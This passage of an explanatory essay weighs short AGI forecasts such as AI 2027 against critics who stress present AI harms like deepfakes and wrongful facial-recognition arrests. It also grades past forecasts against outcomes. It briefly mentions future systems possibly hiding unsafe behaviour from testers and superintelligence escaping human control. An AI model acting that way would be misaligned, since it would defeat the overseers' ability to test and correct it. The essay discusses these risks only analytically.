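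Most of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan propose would be useful whether AGI comes soon or late. The exceptions include promoting open models, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. If the forecasters' November dates are right, governments might have only months to change course. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government as bad at this sort of coordinated policymaking.

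### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 researchers from both camps attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and Narayanan's co-authors were Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

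They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They wanted independent audits, more technical expertise in government and no autonomous control of critical systems by current AI. They thought that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

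They also wrote that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed only narrowly, with median forecasts of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 largely ended that agreement.

The Asterisk statement says that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. It doesn't list observations that would change each side's mind, though its authors said they were working on measurements to tell the two futures apart. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan had also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. Rapid adoption of AI for high-stakes decisions would count against the view as well, since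 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of it when they wrote the essay.

The forecasters' model implies that a leading company's AI would improve faster once the company had automated nearly all its coding and much of its research judgement. If progress did not speed up, their argument for a rapid takeoff would lose its main support. A reader of the joint statement raised a case that would be harder to judge, in which AI does 60–70% of AI research tasks but people still have to supply the new ideas.

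## The objection that forecasts neglect present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how soon AI will transform society. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others object that the whole debate ignores people AI systems have already harmed. This objection would hold even if the forecasters were right about the dates, though most of those who make it also think the dates are fantasy.

### From the pause letter to the People's AI Assembly

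The objection is older than *AI 2027*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (text reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). They cited, among other research, the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose title likens a language model to a parrot that strings words together without understanding them.

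Three days later Gebru and her co-authors replied through DAIR, the research institute she founded (DAIR, 2023). They wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms from these systems". The harms they listed were companies' exploitation of workers and use of other people's data without permission to build products, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces old forms of oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought hype had overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate, writing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers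 traumatised by filtering AI output.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, made the objection a moral one. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called overlooking the damage AI was already doing "a privilege that some of us don't have."

Others soon took up the argument. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about AGI that May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now". At the end of the month, researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* then published an editorial against such warnings. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023), who disagreed with the editorial, quotes its advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses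 risks today".

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024 and attributed the drive to build AGI to a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace this drive to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century and argue that its supporters use the language of safety "to evade accountability". This history can't refute a forecast, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. According to an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety, whereas engineers can test one with a specific application. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their alternative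 as building well-scoped systems.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, accuses the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* of presenting catastrophe as almost certain while real power gathers in a few companies. This misdescribes *AI 2027*, which includes an ending where humanity survives and whose authors had median forecasts later than 2027. El Louadi also cited the lack of any sign that AI was speeding up its own development, but METR's estimate for Anthropic has since weakened that argument.

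Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) for a wider public. They open with a forum in late 2023 where the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say such numbers are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They are just as hostile to people who promise utopia. According to a net.wars review, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), they see "doomers" and "boosters" as alike because both ignore the harm taking place now.

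By autumn 2026 the objection had become part of a broader political campaign. In October the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, co-hosted a People's AI Assembly where Mayor Zohran Mamdani urged public officials to hold AI companies accountable. The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued in November that engineers already have rigorous methods of risk assessment and that claims about extinction don't meet their standards, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026). Her colleague Boyan Milanov blamed AI's "rogue behavior" on companies that had failed to follow standard cybersecurity practice. The Stochastic Parrots statement gave much the same answer in 2023, tracing the damage AI systems do to the companies that build them and the precautions those companies skip.

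Some critics make a milder objection. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risk seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on AGI. It also criticises AI's proponents for treating AGI as inevitable.

### Four separate claims

In these statements, four claims usually appear together, though a person can accept some and reject the others.

The forecasts leave out harms that are already documented. The Stochastic Parrots response to the pause letter slightly overstated this omission. The letter's signatories did ask whether society should automate away all the jobs, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But their concern was the future, and the letter offered little to people who had already lost work.

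Whether an omission is a fault depends on what a document is for. A model that forecasts when an automated coder will arrive has no reason to cover wrongful arrests. A story about how AI will change the world has more reason to, though what *AI 2027* covers should be judged from its text rather than from its critics' summaries. Bender and Hanna explain why such omissions happen so easily. They call "AI" a marketing term that covers at least five kinds of automation, including making decisions, classifying images and generating text. The face-matching programs that police use are a different technology from the language models in AGI forecasts, and they can do harm at their current level of ability.

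The distraction objection is that talk of catastrophe reduces the attention, money or legislation that present harms receive. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) attributes this to a contrast effect, in which misinformation and privacy hazards "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a keynote in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that researchers were neglecting immediate risks such as chatbot addiction. When an audience member replied that these were already well known, she answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

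Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* applies the claim to lawmaking, arguing that political energy in America, Britain and the EU has gone to speculative systems. The essay concedes that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, which shows why examples alone can't prove that forecasts distract from those harms. A critic needs evidence that people would have done more about present harms if they had heard less about AGI.

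The forecasts help the companies they describe. *Nature*'s editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats AGI as central to the industry's pitch to investors. An essay in *Scientific American* accuses corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. These criticisms don't assume that anyone is lying, and Bender and Hanna think some sellers believe their own marketing. A forecast can also be both profitable and correct, as an oil company's forecast of rising demand may be.

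One form of the objection is that known harms have a stronger claim to action than conjectured ones. This is a moral argument, and it doesn't depend on what journalists cover or investors believe. Someone could think that the forecasters are sincere and that talk of AGI distracts nobody, and still hold that governments should first help the people already harmed.

People often accept one claim while rejecting another. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article in *TIME*, Brauner and Chan call for more work on present problems and think it could also help prevent extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the conflict between the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps as "apparent", but the camps often treat it as real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal.

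### The harms on record

The critics' case is strongest when it cites injuries to particular people. El Louadi lists job displacement among the "observable" risks, but his figure of more than 300 million jobs *at risk* is itself a projection. The evidence that AI caused a harm also varies greatly by type of harm.

The evidence of present harm is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Bender and Hanna describe apps that "undress" a person in a photograph, which high-school students have used to harass classmates, and they say that 99% of deepfakes depict women. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to do the same to photographs of women and children. The generated image is itself the injury, so the victim doesn't need statistics to show what caused it. People could fake such pictures before these tools existed, but it took skill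 and time. The number of victims remains uncertain because many never find out or never report it.

Deaths linked to chatbots are much harder to attribute. Families have sued AI companies after teenagers killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for debaters, counts the settlements of January 2026 among the "empirical and current" harms, but a settlement ends a case before a court decides what caused the death. Although a court can read the surviving conversations to see what a chatbot told a teenager, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some would have been suicidal anyway. To show that chatbots raise the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, and account for the possibility that lonely people use chatbots more.

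AI's role in a particular fraud can be clear even when the total loss it has caused is not. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. But victims of an ordinary scam message usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. Some victims of scams that involved AI would also have lost their money to an older trick, so the total lost to these scams would overstate the losses AI caused.

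The cases of discrimination that Bender and Hanna describe come mainly from Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters, after a search of 49 million photographs matched his driving licence to a still from a video of a theft. The detectives acknowledged their mistake only when he held the still next to his face. In February 2023 officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a car theft by someone who was not visibly pregnant. They held her for eleven hours, during which she began having contractions. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched.

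A faulty match led to each arrest, although officers also chose to trust it. These cases don't give an error rate, because calculating one would require the number of searches and the number of wrong matches that police caught before making an arrest. Software that screens job or loan applicants is even harder to study, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. Researchers usually test it by comparing how it treats similar applicants of different races or sexes.

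Bender and Hanna also count war among the present harms. Israel's military used a system called The Gospel to greatly expand its list of targets in Gaza in 2023. They say the system was far from the only factor in the destruction, and its separate contribution to the death toll is unknown.

For young workers, the best evidence is statistical. *Artificial Intelligence* gives a relative fall of about 13% in entry-level employment in jobs exposed to AI. More recently, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs have gone. If the peers' employment had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11% (own calculation). Exposure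 to AI was also not random, so other causes that affected the same occupations, such as technology companies hiring too many people and then stopping, could account for part of the gap. Nor should the gap be read as a sign of general job losses, since the paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Data centres do some of their damage locally, through their demand for electricity, water and land. In October 2026 Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on building them. Meters can measure how much power and water a site uses, but its effect on household bills is harder to work out because fuel prices and grid repairs also raise them. The objection applies to this damage even if AGI never arrives, because companies build the data centres in expectation of it.

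Stochastic Parrots' complaint about data has also gained support since 2023. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, although the settlement concerned pirated copies of books rather than every use of copyrighted work in training.

### What incident databases can and cannot count

Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database collect reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving AI. They are good evidence that a kind of failure has happened, and a hospital or police force can check them for earlier failures before buying a similar product.

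Incident databases are poor evidence of how common a harm is. One entry may describe a single false arrest, while another covers thousands of deepfakes. Journalists write more about famous companies and English-speaking countries. An applicant whom a program unfairly rejected may never know that there was something to report. Slow changes, such as a decline in junior hiring or a rise in electricity bills, don't happen on a particular day, so they are rarely recorded as incidents.

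A rising count also doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. If reported incidents doubled while use of AI quadrupled, reported incidents per use would have halved. The count could also double because more reporters started looking for incidents.

An incident database records zero harm from any disaster that hasn't happened yet. Likewise, El Louadi's table of risks lists the current impact of superintelligence that escapes human control as "None observed." This is accurate, but it would also have been accurate for nuclear accidents a year before the first one.

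The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, avoids ranking risks this way. It covers sexual deepfakes, scams and the water use of data centres alongside the danger that future systems could hide unsafe behaviour from the people testing them. The review describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting before there is clear evidence of a risk may produce useless rules, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make the damage impossible to prevent. It therefore offers some support to each side, because the present harms are real enough for governments to act on now, and a lack of recorded cases is not enough to dismiss future harms.

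### Whether known injuries come first

People who prioritise present harms appeal to urgency as well as certainty. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argued that global priorities "should be not only important, but urgent", and pointed to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. It added that if the signatories really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once.

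The argument that present harms are more urgent is less of a problem for the AI Futures Project than it was for people who thought the danger was decades away. The project now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and has called for companies to stop or slow down. An appeal to urgency can only work against a short-timeline forecast if the forecast is wrong.

Price's essay is the most developed reply to the appeal to certainty. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this reasoning when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than admitting a healthy one. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, their managers overruled them,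 and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude safety standard for AI that might kill everyone. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people would still mean an expected loss of 800 lives (own calculation), and worried scientists give far higher probabilities. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside carries a heavy burden of proof, which he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet.

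Price considers two objections, the first being that nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. He replies that no large trials existed for *Challenger* either, and that people often have to act on experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster, however improbable. Price accepts that his principle needs some protection against this, but thinks the problem doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities aren't tiny.

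Critics find the first reply too hasty. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, as Price himself points out, whereas nobody has built an AGI. When experts in one room give probabilities from 0 to 90%, the expected number of deaths ranges from zero to more than seven billion, and averaging their answers doesn't produce a measurement. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly become less accurate the further ahead they look. The essay accepts that forecasts of one year, and even five, may be reasonable, so its argument does little to weaken the claim that AI will automate AI research next year. The argument is stronger against forecasts of what would happen afterwards, because no forecaster has a record of predicting what a superintelligence does.

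Price's principle says when to take a risk seriously. Deciding what to do about it also depends on whether a measure would work. Let N be the number of people at risk, p the chance of catastrophe without the measure, and r the share of that chance which the measure removes. The measure then saves, on average,

N × p × r

lives. If p is 1% and r is one in 10,000, that is 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. If r is one in 10 million, it is eight (own calculation). A programme against deepfakes or false arrests can show results, so its supporters can estimate its effect. For AGI, r may be as uncertain as p. El Louadi rates the tractability of a misaligned superintelligence as "near-zero", and Gebru and Torres doubt that anyone can test an undefined system for safety. A measure could even do harm, for instance if licensing left a few companies in control of everything.

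This gap in Price's argument narrows as AI companies build systems closer to the ones people fear, because researchers can then test safety methods on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues for starting safety work early because with severe risks "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". The paper covers only such risks but acknowledges that others matter too.

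The critics' other answer is that a calculation of average lives saved treats the harm from waiting as if everyone shared it. In practice it falls on people like Williams and Woodruff, while researchers and executives who face little danger from face-matching software decide that the larger risk should come first. AlgorithmWatch connects such reasoning with longtermism, which gives a change in the probability of extinction more weight than a present improvement such as a new hospital. That criticism applies to arguments that count trillions of future people, but Price's argument needs only the people alive today, who include those the critics speak for. The unequal harm is a strong reason to give the people who suffer most a say in the decision, as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked, but it doesn't show that the larger risk is small.

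The claim that present harms should come first is strongest for redress. Detroit owes something to a man whom its police wrongly arrested, whatever the probability of a catastrophe in 2028. Preventing the next wrongful arrest also requires forecasting, though the forecast can draw on a record of earlier ones. Past cases are a good reason to trust and fund such preventive measures, but not to postpone all work on unprecedented dangers until the familiar ones are gone.

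Some measures address both present harms and future risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that AI could kill millions without being superintelligent, for example through a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons, and that working on today's problems also protects against later ones. Duties to disclose, test and pay for damage could likewise apply to both a face-matching program and a much more powerful AI.

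Laws written only for catastrophes don't have this advantage. *Testimony* (2026), submitted for a New York Senate hearing that January, describes recent state legislation that covers only systems with computing costs above $100 million, and only events that kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion in damage. An "undress" app could harm every girl in a school and still fall far below both limits. *Testimony* supports regulating catastrophic risks, which it considers necessary, and calls for the state to regulate smaller systems as well.

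## How the forecasts have fared so far

Kokotajlo has an unusually long forecasting record because he wrote a story much like *AI 2027* before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described what he thought would happen in AI in each year from 2022 to 2026.

### The essay from 2021

The essay was most accurate about the order in which language models would develop. Kokotajlo expected models that predict text to become chatbots, which would then learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and later to work in groups, assigning tasks and reviewing one another's work. AI companies reached each of these stages at roughly the times he gave. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had made the predictions by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was, and that he had been rather lucky with the exact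 years.

When Scott Alexander introduced *AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten, he listed several errors in Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda, which did not appear.

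Kokotajlo got the date for Diplomacy wrong, but his larger mistake was about how companies would create AI agents. He told Collier that he had expected them to train language models to play games, whereas they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. On propaganda, he had predicted that AI would help drive liberals and conservatives onto separate versions of the internet by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he points out that only the people who run bot farms know how much effect the farms have. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse.

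An outside reader graded the essay more systematically. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Predictions for | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total (arithmetic) | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader also scored each prediction for difficulty, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for something no trend pointed to. Every prediction Kokotajlo got wrong scored at least 3. The grader had the impression that he predicted technology better than its effects on society, and that he slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

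These scores are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who by then worked with Kokotajlo. Some of the claims are also vague enough that fair readers could disagree about them. For example, the grader considered "no substantially bigger models in 2024" one of the most impressive predictions, but Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger ones.

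Nineteen clear successes out of 35 is a very good result for such a detailed story. But people remember the essay partly because it did well, so a fairer test of the method would include every detailed AI scenario from that time. A similar pattern appears in one other scenario, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, which Dubach (2026) graded in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. By May 2026, events had largely supported its forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but most of the political changes it predicted had not happened or had gone into reverse.

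### How the group grades AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) grades the group's own scenario. It gives each numerical prediction a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed. If the scenario has a company reaching a certain revenue in six months and the real company takes twelve, the multiplier is 0.5. The group then averages the multipliers.

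| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | well behind |
| 80% time horizon | a typical model run at the story's speed | slightly longer | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
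| AI's speed-up of software research | growth from a higher starting point | similar growth from a lower starting point, by the group's own estimate | 0.17 |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly as predicted | mostly on pace |

Scores on the programming benchmark fell most clearly short of the forecast. They started at 72%, and by the middle of 2025 they had risen by only a fifth of the predicted amount (own calculation). The group said secrecy made it hard to check the computing forecast for the largest single training run, but its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

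Whether time horizons have grown faster or slower than forecast depends on the comparison. They grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line on the group's publicised graph.

Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, which the group summarised as roughly 65%. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants that could run errands, and few people used them. Coding agents were more successful, as the scenario had predicted. The leading American company was zero to two months ahead in the race, instead of the expected three to nine. A reader asked how the group could judge the size of the lead without naming the leader. The group admitted that one prediction, that companies would write down rules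 for how their models should behave, was already true when it published the scenario.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead repeated the exercise in August 2026 and got 70–90%. They thought the story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but its account of the middle of the year was less so. In the story, China's government starts to take AI seriously, merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The forecasters are not China experts, but they thought they would have heard if this had happened. The story was about right on the gap between Chinese and US AI, which is six months in the story and about four by Epoch AI's index.

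The forecasters' largest numerical error was on how much the public thinks about AI, which hadn't increased in the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. One of the forecasters agreed that readers should trust the survey over the group's impression. He also accepted the criticism that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster and perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace the group uses to estimate dates.

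### From a pace to a date

Dividing the time an event takes in the story by the multiplier gives the time it would take at the world's actual pace. The story begins in April 2025, so an event set in January 2027 comes 21 months in. If the world moves at 0.65 times the story's speed, the event takes 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and happens in December 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives in December 2027 in the story, would take about 49 months and arrive in May 2029.

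| Pace (own calculation) | Event due January 2027 | Event due December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58, lowest average by category | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65, February summary | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75, Kokotajlo's figure in August | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84, median of single predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 0.90, top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

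The group reached the same result for 0.65, a takeoff lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in companies' computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the pace may have increased. At a pace of 0.65, the world would have reached month 6.5 of the story by February 2026, ten months after the start. At 0.75, it would have reached month twelve by August, after sixteen months. It would therefore have covered 5.5 months of the story in six months, a pace of about 0.92 (own calculation). Some of that apparent acceleration may only reflect changes in the group's grading.

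### How far to trust the multiplier

The February average would have been much higher if the group had counted every prediction equally, which gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The group chose to count each category equally because its main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI, so it cares more about direct signs of ability. This is a sensible reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse. But the difference between 58% and 84% moves the start of the takeoff by eleven months, and there is no way to tell from the data which average is right.

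In August the forecasters also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing the benchmarks probably raised the average, because SWE-bench scores had been so far behind, while removing the computing predictions may have lowered it. They also split the estimate of AI's effect on research into one for public models and one for models inside the companies. The rise from 65% to 75% or more is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it would be if both gradings had used the same list.

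Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that the average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, which have no direct connection to what AI can do in practice. He thought the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, on which the group had given itself only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they had predicted that AI's speed-up would grow from 1.1x to 1.3x over some period, but later decided that it had started at 1.0x and had now reached 1.14x. The gain is 0.04 measured from the old starting point, or 20% of the predicted 0.2, but 0.14 measured from the new one, or 70%. Kokotajlo said the real growth had been similar to what they expected, but from a lower level. Newman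 added corrections to his essay.

Their answer explains the 17% but doesn't remove the error, because if the speed-up starts lower and grows at the expected rate, it still reaches every later level late. The forecasters also can't observe the speed-up directly, as Lifland pointed out, so they were comparing one of their own guesses with another.

Newman had also cited a score of 80% for revenue. Lifland explained that the score averaged revenue, which was ahead of the story, and valuation, which had been far behind. A few months after the February grading, he thought valuations had caught up, with OpenAI and Anthropic trading on private markets at around $1 trillion, the story's figure for April 2026. A reader who trusted only official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion.

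Kokotajlo considers revenue good evidence of real ability because customers pay for what works. Newman agreed that revenue deserved attention but read it differently. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $60 billion a year, which he considered extraordinarily high for such a young technology but very low for AI as powerful as the benchmarks imply. This suggested to him that the benchmarks miss something.

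### Whether early accuracy says anything about the takeoff

Another reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, progress continues fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first right doesn't show that the second will happen. A pace multiplier doesn't resolve this objection, because it measures only how fast the world is moving along the story's path, on the assumption that the world is following it. If AI turned out to be unable to take over research, the multiplier could stay at 0.75 until the takeoff was due and then drop to almost zero.

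Kokotajlo thinks his record should make people trust the new scenario somewhat more, though he told Collier that the right amount was "not infinite". *AI 2027* should be easier to get right than his 2021 essay because it looks less far ahead. But it contains more technological changes, including AI that learns continuously, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. Collier found his record unsettling because she is temperamentally a moderate on such questions. When she said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, he answered that economists who applied this rule 200 years ago would not have believed what has happened since. She pointed out that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution, and he agreed.

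Newman wrote that the explosive view and its rivals make the same predictions until AI can do almost everything people can. Lifland objected that if this were literally true, no evidence before that point could favour one view over another, and Newman softened the sentence. Lifland expects such evidence to appear, but worries that people will fail to change their minds because it will need careful interpretation.

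Several predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. In the story, the leading company then has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. At the story's speed, the April 2025 model puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's figure from May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take about 5.3 doublings, or one about every six weeks (own calculation). Because the predicted curve gets steeper, a forecast that was on pace in February could fall far behind by December even if the measured trend does not slow. The group's newer model, adjusted to run at the story's speed, gives a horizon of about a year, so a result that matched one model's prediction would contradict the other's.

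In February the group expected that even these results would not make anyone highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. METR's November report on Anthropic is more informative, because it concerns AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters used it to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up, which was about five months ahead of the story. Reaching month 24 of the story in month 19 is a pace of about 1.26 times the story's (own calculation). The group had done worst on this subject in February. The pace depends on METR's very rough estimate for a single company. Naam reaches the opposite conclusion using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the real research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than *AI 2027* predicted, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

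### How other forecasters did

A survey by the website AI Digest shows how well a larger group predicted 2025. The 421 respondents, recruited mainly through X and the site's newsletter, were far from typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the true value.

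| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
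| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two others, and overestimated it on SWE-bench, where *AI 2027* also made its clearest early mistake. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had expected companies not to report high scores, since these might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

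Revenue surprised respondents most. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

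Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but a single case is weak evidence of that, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. A similar question about persuasion has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

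People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group was right about AGI.

Most other forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd says he underestimated it too. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating the companies' hype, but his own figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low.

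The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts AGI around 2050, but the institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

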